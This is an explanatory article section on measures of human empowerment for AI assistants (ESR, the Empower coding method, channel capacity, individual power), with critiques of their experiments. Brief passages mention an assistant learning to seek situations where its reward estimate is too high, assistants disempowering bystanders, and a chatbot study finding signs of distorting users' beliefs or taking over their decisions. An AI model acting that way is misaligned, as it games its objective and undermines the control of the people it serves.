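The mistake does not affect the 2024 algorithm, which estimates the average, or the paper's theorem, which links effective empowerment to reward under further assumptions. It does affect what can be promised about an assistant, because increasing effective empowerment does not necessarily enlarge the set of futures open to a person. An assistant that does enlarge this set may get almost no credit if the new futures depend on actions the person seldom takes.

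### Learning the score from what follows

To calculate effective empowerment directly, an assistant would need the person's policy and the probabilities of all later states. The method in the 2024 paper, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), instead learns an estimate from examples. It works like a guessing game in which two players see the same moment and a list of later states, and must pick the one that really followed. Only one player knows what the person did at that moment. The larger that player's advantage, the more the person's action affected what followed.

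Neural networks take the place of the players, and learn to turn states and actions into lists of numbers, or vectors:

1. The person and the assistant act together for a while. The system stores the states and both parties' actions, and pairs each moment with a state that came some random number of steps later.
2. One network turns the state and both actions into a vector $\phi(s, a_R, a_H)$. A second makes a vector $\phi'(s, a_R)$ without the person's action, and a third makes a vector $\psi(s^+)$ from the later state.
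3. Training adjusts the networks so that each moment's vector has a large inner product with the vector of the state that really followed it, and small ones with the later states of other moments. This kind of training is called contrastive learning.
4. The difference between the two inner products becomes the assistant's reward:

$$r = \big(\phi(s, a_R, a_H) - \phi'(s, a_R)\big)^{\top} \psi(s^+) \approx \log \frac{p(s^+ \mid s, a_R, a_H)}{p(s^+ \mid s, a_R)} + \text{constant}$$

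5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's policy to collect more of this reward, and the cycle starts again.

With perfect training, each inner product would measure how much more likely the later state is after this moment than in general. The subtraction cancels how common that state is in general, leaving the difference made by the person's action. With the habitual presser, a perfectly trained system would give the assistant 0.15 bits most of the time and 4.9 bits when the person presses a rare button, for an average of 0.63 bits.

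Both players know the assistant's action, so the assistant can't earn reward merely by making the future depend on its own choices. In a test without this information, learning became significantly harder, most of all in grids with many blocks. An assistant that maximised only the immediate reward did far worse than one that also valued the person's later influence.

Myers and colleagues treat the leftover term as a constant, which would not change which behaviour is best. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use the same pair of comparisons in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, but say the leftover terms can depend on the situation and the action, and vanish only with perfect training and an unlimited number of alternative futures to compare. Some of their estimates for single actions are negative, although the true value can't be. An error that varies between situations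 is more serious for ESR than for a method that only measures empowerment, because an assistant that maximises the estimate could learn to seek out situations where it is too high.

### Moving blocks and cooking soup

Myers and colleagues presented the ESR results at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024. The first experiments extended AvE's block-moving task, which had two blocks in this comparison, to versions with five, seven and ten blocks. They compared ESR with AvE, AvE's own goal-inference method, a method that inferred the person's reward from their behaviour, and an assistant that acted at random. Each result is an average over 20 training runs.

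With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached about the same reward, but AvE learned faster. With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. The two inference methods also failed on all but the easiest version.

The other experiments used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour (behavioural cloning). It picked up and cooked ingredients, while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around. Everything had to pass through a narrow corridor in the kitchen called Cramped Room, and go round a ring-shaped kitchen in Coordination Ring. The table gives the average game reward.

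| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR came first in all three kitchens. The random assistant is the most informative comparison, because neither of the other methods clearly beat it in any kitchen. ESR beat it by 21% in Asymmetric Advantages, 40% in Coordination Ring and 32% in Cramped Room. These improvements are real, but much smaller than ESR's eighteenfold advantage over AvE in Cramped Room. The Coordination Ring figure comes from only five training runs.

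In one episode of Coordination Ring, the trained assistant waited for the person to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the person's lead. A helper aiming only to finish dishes would presumably have filled the other pot first.

These experiments don't settle whether effective empowerment is a better target than capacity, because ESR and AvE differ in both what they measure and how they estimate it. AvE uses a rough proxy for capacity, while ESR learns from the behaviour of the person it is helping. A fair test would use equally good estimators for both measures.

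The simulated people may also have suited the measure. A policy that imitates recorded play reproduces some of its variety, so its actions are probably less predictable than those of one practised cook in their own kitchen. The 2024 experiments included no real people and did not test an assistant with a simulated person who was both skilled and fully predictable.

### Uses of the measure since 2024

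Several groups have since adopted effective empowerment in different forms, sometimes for purposes other than assistance. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a version with γ = 0 for coding assistants. Song and colleagues apply the measure to AI agents themselves, to judge how capable they are without writing tasks for them. They tested agents built on models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, in text versions of a block-moving grid and the Tower of Hanoi. Both puzzles are small enough to calculate the true values, and the estimates ranked situations in much the same order as the true values (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

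They also calculated capacity in these games. As they added blocks or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below capacity, and their rewards fell. The gap shows how much available influence the agents did not use. In a test of web browsing, estimated empowerment rose with performance on three kinds of site but not on the fourth, a shopping site, where the difficulty may have been reasoning about prices.

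In another test, agents handled customer service for a shop, and nearly all of them failed. The smallest models had the highest effective empowerment because they invented many different invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message. Their actions therefore had many distinguishable effects, but none of these helped a customer. The person who slips on the panel gains influence in the same way.

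*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "effective empowerment" differently, to mean the mutual information between which of its learned skills an agent uses and what happens later. The agent trains these skills to be as easy to tell apart as possible, so the figure approaches capacity from below and serves as an estimate of it. A second policy then looks for states where the estimate is high. In Crafter, a survival game, agents trained this way began to build shelters at night. This setting has no person whose habits the measure must account for. A person's actual policy is not trained to make its effects distinguishable, so the mutual information under it may stay far below capacity indefinitely.

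An assistant can also take influence away from people it isn't trying to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what they could do, and assistants that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The 96% figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps.

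Yang and colleagues define empowerment under the policies that the user and bystander actually follow, but their algorithm estimates it as if everybody moved at random. The simulated people plan the shortest route to their goals. Yang and colleagues say this mismatch affected the results, because an assistant that expected the bystander to wander at random had less reason to freeze them. But the state in their model includes everyone's goals, so a planner's next move is fully predictable from it. If the algorithm had used the actual policies, both the user and the bystander would have had zero empowerment from the start by the measure of Myers and colleagues, and no assistant could have reduced it.

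## Using a language model as the description of the person

Effective empowerment depends on how the person acts, so an assistant needs a description of the person's behaviour. When the person is writing text, a language model can provide one, because it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Ellis, Myers and colleagues use a language model this way in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which introduces Empower, a method for training coding assistants. The paper was released in 2025 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

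The setting is autocomplete. The assistant suggests some code, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then types more. The state is the code so far, and the programmer's action is the next token, a short piece of text such as a word or a symbol. While programmers type predictable code, they have little influence as measured by effective empowerment. Empower therefore trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and leave the rest to the programmer. An assistant like this would press the first button for the person on the four-button panel who always pressed it.

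### Completing only what is predictable

The surprise of a piece of text is −log<sub>2</sub> of its probability. Text with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and text with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. Empower prepares its training examples as follows:

1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model $\hat\pi$ to calculate the surprise of each token after the cut, given all the text before that token.
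3. Add up these surprises and keep the longest stretch whose total stays under a threshold η:

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that stretch when it sees the text before the cut.

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut and $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens. The threshold affects only the training examples, so when somebody uses the assistant, it doesn't calculate surprise.

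Suppose a program searches a list for large numbers, and the cut falls just after `for i in range(`. The probabilities in this table are made up for illustration.

| Next piece of code | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Running total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `len(` | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| `nums` | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| `)):` | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| `if` | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.53 |
| `nums[i]` | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.85 |
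| `>` | 0.35 | 1.51 | 3.37 |
| `limit` | 0.25 | 2.00 | 5.37 |

With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the example ends after `)):`, before the code specifies what the loop does. With a threshold of 4 bits, it continues through `if nums[i] >` and leaves only the limit to the programmer. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 with simulated programmers and 4 with real ones. The lower threshold keeps stretches to which the model assigns a probability above 80%, and the higher one reduces that cutoff to 6.25%.

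Because the method adds up the surprise of each token, a stretch can also end where the next token is easy to predict. If every token is 99% likely, a threshold of 0.32 ends the stretch after 22 tokens. The stopping points therefore match the programmer's decisions only approximately.

Which decisions Empower treats as the programmer's depends on the information the language model has. The model is given the code so far but not the problem the programmer is trying to solve. If a very capable model were given the problem too, it might predict the whole solution, and the same threshold would then leave the whole program to the assistant.

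### From influence to surprise

Ellis and colleagues relate the method to effective empowerment with γ = 0, which leaves only the influence of the next token on a later text $\ell^+$:

$$I(\ell_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The entropy being subtracted can't be negative, so the token's influence is at most its own entropy. Entropy is the average surprise, and the method estimates it from a single sample, the surprise of the token that comes next. If that surprise is low, the programmer apparently gives up little influence by letting the assistant write the token.

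A low upper bound rules out much influence, but a high one doesn't show any. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to call a new variable `total` or `result`. The choice has an entropy of 1 bit, although the program runs the same either way. If they write `<` 95% of the time and `<=` otherwise, that choice has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but it may determine whether the program works. With the stricter threshold, the assistant would stop before the variable name but fill in the comparison.

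How loose the bound is depends on what counts as the outcome. With γ = 0, the later text is the text immediately after the token is added, so it contains the token. The bound is then exact, and the variable name has 1 bit of influence over the text. But the name has no influence over what the program does, which the programmer probably cares about more.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give the same example of a model that is unsure about a variable name when nothing is wrong with the code. They asked 30 programmers to correct AI-written code and tested two ways of highlighting parts that might need attention. Highlighting the tokens that the model considered least likely worked no better than having no highlights, but highlighting the tokens that other programmers had tended to change in the same code made people faster and their edits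 more targeted.

Estimating entropy from one sample adds noise. For the comparison above, the estimate is 0.07 bits when the programmer writes `<` and 4.32 when they write `<=`, although the true entropy is 0.29. These errors average out over many examples if the model's probabilities match the programmer's. If they don't match, the average surprise is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 \hat\pi] = H(\pi_H) + D_{KL}(\pi_H \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

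The second term can't be negative, so a mismatched model makes the programmer look less predictable than they are. Suppose a programmer always names a loop counter `index`, but the model gives that name a probability of 5%. The choice has no entropy, but its surprise under the model is 4.32 bits every time. An assistant trained on this programmer's code would stop before a word they always type, which is a fairly harmless mistake.

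The formula applies only if the sampled text comes from the person being assisted. In the experiments, it came from Gemma-3-27B-it, a Google language model that had attempted 4,138 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. The untrained version of each assistant then measured how surprising this text was. If Gemma usually writes `i`, the assistant learns to suggest `i`, and a person who prefers `index` has to delete it. The average surprise of Gemma's text isn't an upper bound on this person's influence, since they may be choosing freely where Gemma is predictable.

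In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) studied 136 developers at two open-source organisations, Apache and Spring. Further training on a developer's earlier code made a general model better at predicting their later code. Training on the whole organisation's code usually worked better, because there was more of it. With the smallest model, this organisation-wide training significantly improved predictions for 64% of the developers. Measuring surprise with a model trained on their team's code would probably help Empower describe its users better.

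### Simulated programmers

Gemma also played the programmer in the main simulated study, which used 554 competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Each problem allowed up to 50 rounds. In each round, the assistant made a suggestion, and Gemma accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to ten tokens. Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with untrained models, with or without a cap on suggestion length, and with models trained to reproduce the next 10 or 20 tokens of a program. They repeated the study with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the programmer and as the source of the training programs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

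| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Untrained, at most 10 tokens | Untrained, no cap | Trained on next 10 tokens | Trained on next 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Gemma | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 15.6 | 17.0 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
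| Llama | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 17.4 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

Empower came first in every row, although its smallest lead, 21.8% against 19.8%, is within the margin of error. It also led on a score that subtracts a little for each token the programmer has to read or write. The comparison with the ten-token cap is the most useful, because it suggests that Empower's advantage doesn't come only from making short suggestions. When Llama was the programmer, it accepted the capped suggestions more often than Empower's but solved fewer problems with them.

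The 2025 abstract reports that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on program text. The table doesn't support an average that high. Compared with training on the next 20 tokens, the average improvement over the three assistants is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only the Llama assistant paired with the Llama programmer comes close to 192%. The ICML abstract omits this figure but keeps the main results of the study with people.

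The published results don't include a simulated programmer working alone. They therefore show that Empower was better than the other assistants, but not that it was better than no assistant. A bad suggestion can introduce a bug, so some of the other assistants may have made the programmer do worse than it would have alone.

The simulation also gave the assistants an unusually accurate description of the person, because the same model played the programmer and wrote the training programs. This helped the trained baselines too, so it doesn't explain Empower's lead over them. But real programmers will match the training text less closely. Simulated users differ from people in other ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The models behaved more uniformly, cooperated more and pushed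 back less when something went wrong.

### Eighteen real programmers

In the study with people, Ellis and colleagues compared an Empower version of Llama-3.1-8B with the untrained model, capped at 20 tokens. They chose this pair, and the threshold of 4 bits, because pilot participants tended to prefer them. The 4-bit threshold made the assistant much less cautious than the one in the simulation. A 12-token suggestion passes it if its tokens are about 80% likely on average, while the simulation's threshold of 0.32 requires about 98%.

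Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, either moving a player around a grid with lava squares or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked for 25 minutes without an assistant, then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
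| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Seventeen said they had to delete less of Empower's work. Only 11 found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

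The differences in acceptance (p = 0.0002) and deletions (p = 0.012) were also significant, but the counts make them less impressive. At these rates, participants accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's higher acceptance rate thus came from making fewer unwanted suggestions, not more welcome ones. Its suggestions were about half as long, yet participants deleted only a quarter fewer characters. The simulation included a ten-token cap to test whether short suggestions were enough, but the study with people had no baseline with equally short suggestions.

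Ellis and colleagues did not report whether people solved more problems or worked faster with Empower, and people's preferences can't show whether they did. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, had 243 people solve programming tasks, most of them with help from one of seven language models. How often programmers accepted suggestions was related to how helpful they found the assistant, but not necessarily to how well they performed.

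Preferences are also weak evidence of empowerment in the everyday sense. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs or take over decisions that depend on their values. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe signs of this got a thumbs-up more often than average. These problems were concentrated in personal matters such as relationships, so they are weak evidence about coding assistants. But an assistant can be popular without increasing anyone's control, and neither of the Empower studies measured the programmer's influence directly.

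### Knowing when to stop

The results do support the practical idea that a coding assistant should stop when it is unsure what the programmer wants. Much larger evidence comes from a method that doesn't use empowerment at all. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, trained an assistant to leave a marked gap where it is unsure, so that the programmer can jump to the gap and fill it in. They start from the cost of editing. Leaving a gap is worthwhile when the probability of the model's best guess is below

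$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of filling a gap}}{\text{cost of correcting a mistake}}.$$

If correcting a mistake takes four times as much effort as filling a gap, the assistant should guess only when it is more than 75% sure. In a test of 1.8 million interactions with real users, the assistant that could leave gaps reduced the time spent reading and editing each suggestion by 31% and the number of cursor movements and edits by 37%. Its suggestions were slightly longer than those of the assistant that always guessed, so the reductions didn't come from writing less. *R-U-SURE?* (2023) had similarly chosen the length of suggestions by estimating their usefulness across many things the programmer might intend.

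Zhu and colleagues' reasoning gives a threshold that depends on how harmful mistakes are, which Empower's threshold in bits doesn't take into account. They also tried fixed thresholds, replacing every sufficiently uncertain token from an untrained model with a gap. This gave no net benefit because badly placed gaps cancelled out the gains from well-placed ones. Empower uses its threshold to choose training examples, so this result doesn't show that Empower fails. But it suggests that learning from programmers' edits could work better than using a single threshold for every situation.

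Neither Empower study tested what happens when people use such an assistant for months or years, and setting γ to 0 leaves long-term effects out of the objective too. Studies of other AI tools suggest they can change how people work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that those who used AI wrote much more code and deleted much more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. Most (82%) reported spending less time writing code, and their work had shifted towards directing and checking what the AI produced. For these engineers, the next token is becoming a less useful description of what they decide.

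Suggestions may also make people easier to predict. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) cites an experiment by Arnold and colleagues in which people who typed with suggestions wrote shorter and more predictable text. If the same happens with code, more of a programmer's code would fall under Empower's threshold, and the assistant would write more of it. Fifteen minutes with each assistant is too short to test this.

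## What channel capacity assumes about the person, and a measure that allows for mistakes

An assistant that maximises channel capacity doesn't need a model of how the person behaves, so it can't be misled by an inaccurate one. But leaving out the person's behaviour has much the same effect as assuming that they can make perfect use of the options available to them.

### The ideal user

The argument for this has four steps:

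1. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce, so it counts every action with a distinguishable effect.
2. People can use an action to get what they want only if they know what it does, carry it out correctly and can spare the effort of picking it out from the alternatives.
3. The calculation includes nothing about what the person knows, how often they slip or how much effort choosing takes.
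4. Capacity is therefore the influence of an ideal user, who knows every effect, never slips and chooses without effort. A real person may have much less.

Suppose a safe has a four-digit code. The person can leave it shut or open it by typing the right digits, so capacity is 1 bit. This holds whether or not they know the code, because the maximum includes the policy of typing the right digits. Someone who types codes at random has an effective empowerment of about 0.0015 bits. An assistant that told them the code would give them real control over the safe without changing capacity.

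Capacity does reward some information. If the safe picks a new code at random every day, no fixed choice of digits works reliably. A display that shows the day's code then raises closed-loop capacity from almost 0 to 1 bit, as the lamp did on the panel with random wiring. This is because the ideal user knows every fixed fact in the assistant's model of the world, but not the result of a random draw.

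An assistant could also increase capacity by making the effects of a person's actions harder to understand. It could encrypt the person's keystrokes with a secret key and use the result to select one of a million outcomes. The person's channel capacity would be about 20 bits, but they wouldn't know what to type to get the outcome they wanted.

Designers can allow for slips by measuring the channel from the person's intention instead of from the button they press. If someone presses the intended button on the four-door panel 90% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time, the capacity from intention to door is 1.37 bits instead of 2. But calculating this figure requires a description of how the person slips, and one attraction of capacity was that it didn't require one.

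The assumption resembles the one Ng and Russell made when they inferred rewards from behaviour they took to be optimal, but it causes different errors. If someone presses the wrong button by accident, an assistant that assumes optimal behaviour infers that they wanted the wrong door. An assistant that maximises capacity infers nothing from the press, but it errs later when it trades options the person can use for options only an ideal user could.

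Errors in the assumption of optimal behaviour are also easier to notice, because it predicts what the person will do. Seeing someone press a button by mistake and then press another is evidence against it. Channel capacity doesn't predict what the person will do, so watching them can't show that the score is too high.

### Long-run options and a fence on the stairs

Assuming an ideal user is easier to defend over long periods. Money, health and knowledge help with almost any long-term aim, so people with very different aims have reason to acquire much the same things first. Some advocates of empowerment conclude that an assistant can serve people's long-term aims by increasing their long-run options, without learning their values in detail. Those values may also change over the decades, so an assistant that had learned them precisely could end up pursuing outdated ones.

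The advocates concede that this leaves out short-term wants. Someone who spends $100 on a good meal has fewer options afterwards, so an assistant that maximised only long-run empowerment would always advise against it. The advocates would have the assistant learn short-term wants separately, which they expect to be the easier problem. But people also want fun and company for decades, and for their own sake, so empowerment may leave out some long-term wants too.

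Mistakes are a separate problem. People put fences at the top of stairs, restrict the sale of dangerous drugs and design sockets that hide live wires. These measures all remove options, and most people are glad of them. Critics argue that an assistant can't recognize that a fence is useful unless it has a model of human irrationality, because a perfectly rational person would never fall. They add that building this model is most of the difficulty of aligning AI.

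The advocates reply that a fence is empowering in the long run, since death and disability remove far more options than the fence does. On their view, the assistant doesn't need to model anyone's irrationality. A child may not understand that stairs are dangerous, but the assistant does, so it should calculate the child's empowerment from its own better understanding of the world.

This reply leaves out how likely the child is to fall. Suppose the child can reach eight rooms without a fence (3 bits) and four with one (2 bits), and a bad fall would confine the child to bed (0 bits). If the assistant calculates capacity once, over a long horizon, the fence can only lower it, because capacity is a maximum over everything the child could do, including walking down the stairs safely every time. The assistant could instead predict which states will follow and average their capacities. The fence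 is then better if the chance of a fall is above one in three. The assistant can predict the effects of a fall from what it knows about stairs, but the chance of a fall depends on the child.

The critics are therefore right that the assistant needs a description of the person's mistakes, but they overstate how hard it is to get. To predict a child's falls, the assistant needs accident statistics but no theory of what the child really wants. Drugs are harder, because the assistant can predict that someone will take a drug without knowing whether taking it is a mistake.

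The advocates also accept that people might misuse the power an assistant gives them. They think this is unlikely to be disastrous, partly because empowering people should include helping them foresee the consequences of their actions. Empowerment in the everyday sense does include this help, but increasing channel capacity often doesn't, as the safe with the fixed code shows.

### Limiting how many options count

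One way to weaken the assumption is to limit how many action sequences a person can keep in mind. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tried this with simulated agents in *Impoverished Empowerment*, which studies how animals might estimate empowerment, not assistance. They considered it implausible that an animal could explore every possible action sequence. Their agent looks at all the short sequences but can remember only a few.

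The method first calculates capacity in the usual way. It then uses the information bottleneck to group action sequences with similar outcomes, and keeps the most typical sequence from each group. In one test, an agent among walls could move in four directions for three steps, which gave it 64 sequences leading to only 16 different places. When it could keep 16 sequences, the agent kept one route to each place and lost no empowerment. When it could keep only 12, it dropped the four places that were easiest to reach by several routes.

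With a tighter limit, the agent mostly kept places that only one sequence could reach. When it could remember four of the 4,096 six-step sequences, each of the four led somewhere that no other sequence did. When each step was also given a 5% chance of going in a random direction, the agent chose routes into different rooms, so that a random step was less likely to turn one route into another.

The limit also made longer plans practical to compute. The agent built 15-step sequences by extending its 16 remembered routes five steps at a time, so it examined 33,792 sequences instead of more than a billion. It still reached the furthest points in each direction.

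Anthony and colleagues used the limit to select useful actions and gave up scoring states. An assistant could apply it to scoring by capping the number of options it counts. If a person can handle four options, a panel with a thousand buttons then scores the same as a panel with four, so the assistant has no reason to avoid clutter. The limit also concerns only how many options the person can use, not which ones. A forgetful person would be more likely to remember places that can be reached by several routes, but the method drops those places first.

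### Charging for departures from habit

Another way to weaken the assumption is to let the person depart from their habits, but at a price. The following measure illustrates the idea and is not an established proposal:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \max_{p}\ \big[\, I_p(A; S' \mid s) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_H) \,\big]$$

As in capacity, the maximum is over distributions $p$ over the person's actions. The score is the influence in bits minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from the person's actual policy $\pi_H$. When λ is 0, there is no penalty and the measure is capacity. As λ grows, the best $p$ moves towards $\pi_H$, and the score approaches effective empowerment for a single action.

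For the person who presses the first button 90% of the time, with λ set to 1, pressing all four buttons equally often scores only 0.28, because it would carry 2 bits but diverge from habit by 1.72 bits. Keeping to the habit involves no divergence and scores 0.63. The highest score, 1.16, comes from pressing the first button 63% of the time and each of the others 12%. The last column of the table gives the increase in the score when the fourth button opens its own door instead of the third door.

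| λ | Best share for the first button | Score (bits) | Gain from a separate fourth door (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (capacity) | 25% | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 63% | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 87% | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| No limit (effective empowerment) | 90% | 0.63 | 0.07 |

Choosing a small λ means assuming that the person could easily start using buttons they now ignore, and choosing a large one means assuming that they are more or less stuck with their habits. One person may ignore the fourth button because they don't want what is behind the door it opens, and another because they have never worked out what it does. Both press the same buttons, but only the first could start using the fourth tomorrow. An assistant can't tell which λ to use from the presses alone. It would have to see what happens when the person's reasons change, for example when they need something behind that door. The right λ probably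 also depends on the time allowed, since people can learn habits over a year that they can't learn in an afternoon.

Someone who always presses the first button scores 0 for every λ above 0, because the divergence is infinite for any action they never take. An assistant could assume that they would rarely press each of the other buttons, but the score then depends on how rarely. With λ = 1, the score is 0.26 bits if the assistant assumes one press in a thousand for each of those buttons, and 0.01 bits if it assumes one in a million.

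Reinforcement learning methods commonly penalise an agent for diverging from a default policy. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) does this for an agent that collects rewards, and also optimises the default policy. Optimising the default is reasonable for a machine, but here the default is a real person's behaviour.

### Counting the goals a fallible person could reach

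*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) replaced the ideal user with an explicit model of a fallible one. Their measure, individual power, adds up how reliably the person could reach each of many possible goals. They gave it a more rigorous basis in 2026.

A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as all the states in which the third door is open. The assistant has a goal-conditioned policy $\pi_H(a \mid s, g)$, a model of how the person would act if they had goal $g$. For each goal, it calculates the person's capability:

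$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The average in the last line is over the next state $s'$, given the person's goal-conditioned policy and the assistant's own policy. The assistant works backwards from the final states. The discount factor $\gamma_h$ is slightly below 1, so goals count for less the longer they take to reach. For example, a goal might take three steps, where the person succeeds at each with probability 0.9 and a failure is final. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.95, the capability is then (0.95 × 0.9)³ ≈ 0.63.

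Individual power combines the capabilities:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and reduces the weight of unreliable goals. Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has log<sub>2</sub> $k$ bits, the same value that channel capacity gives. With ζ = 2, the term $C_g^2$ is the probability of reaching goal $g$ in both of two independent attempts.

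The table shows all three measures for the working panel with four doors. Each door is a possible goal, ζ is 2, and delays don't matter.

| Person | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants the first door, never slips | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always wants the first door, slips 10% of the time | 2 | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| Wants another door 10% of the time, never slips | 2 | 0.63 | 2 |
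| Presses at random whatever they want | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Individual power corrects the oddest results of effective empowerment. The expert with one fixed goal gets the full 2 bits, because they could open any door if they wanted to, and the person who can't read the labels gets the lowest score. The measure also gives different scores to the two people in the middle rows, whose presses look identical, so the assistant can't calculate the scores from the presses alone. It has to predict what the expert would do if they wanted a door they have never opened, and whether a model can learn to do this is an open problem.

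The scores can be negative because the calculation counts only the four doors as goals. Heitzig and Potham's general definition requires every state to belong to some goal. The starting state then counts as a goal the person has already attained, so individual power can't fall below 0. They drop this requirement when they compare the measure with capacity.

In the safe example, someone who doesn't know the code has a capability of 1 for keeping the safe shut and 1/10,000 for opening it, for a total of about 0 bits. Telling them the code raises the total to 1 bit, so the assistant has a reason to do so.

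### Modelling habits and slips

Heitzig and Potham leave the model of the person open but suggest one example. With some probability the person acts out of habit, following a default policy that may reflect social norms, and otherwise they choose by the Boltzmann formula, with a coefficient β that can differ between situations. Suppose someone presses the first button out of habit 30% of the time, whatever they want, and otherwise presses the right one. Their capability is 1 for the first door and 0.7 for each of the others, which gives log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 3 × 0.49) ≈ 1.30 bits. Because β can vary, the assistant also gains by creating situations in which people choose well, for instance by not rushing them.

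### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive their measure of individual power from axioms, which are conditions they think such a measure should satisfy. For a single goal, capability may depend only on the probabilities of what happens. It must be 0 only when the goal is out of reach, 1 when the person has attained it and less than 1 before then. These and three more technical axioms allow more than one formula. They say they chose the simplest, a discounted probability, for pragmatic reasons.

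The axioms for combining goals determine more of the formula:

- The labels of the goals don't matter, every increase in capability increases power, and a goal the person can't reach adds nothing. With an independence condition, this makes power a function of a sum over goals.
- Moving capability from a less reliable goal to a more reliable one increases power, so the terms of the sum must grow faster than capability itself.
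- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. Only terms of the form $C^\zeta$ satisfy this.
- If the person faces two unconnected situations, their powers add up. This requires the logarithm.

The preference for reliability distinguishes individual power from capacity. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in all. Capacity is 1 bit for both people, because the outcome reveals which option each chose. With ζ = 2, individual power is 1 bit for the first person and 0 for the second.

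Ignoring the labels makes the result depend heavily on how the designers divide up the world. If they list one goal behind the first door and ten variants of a goal behind the second, opening the second door counts for up to ten times as much in the sum. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion. One remedy they consider is to make every state a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Channel capacity has the same problem, as the example of turning pages with either hand showed.

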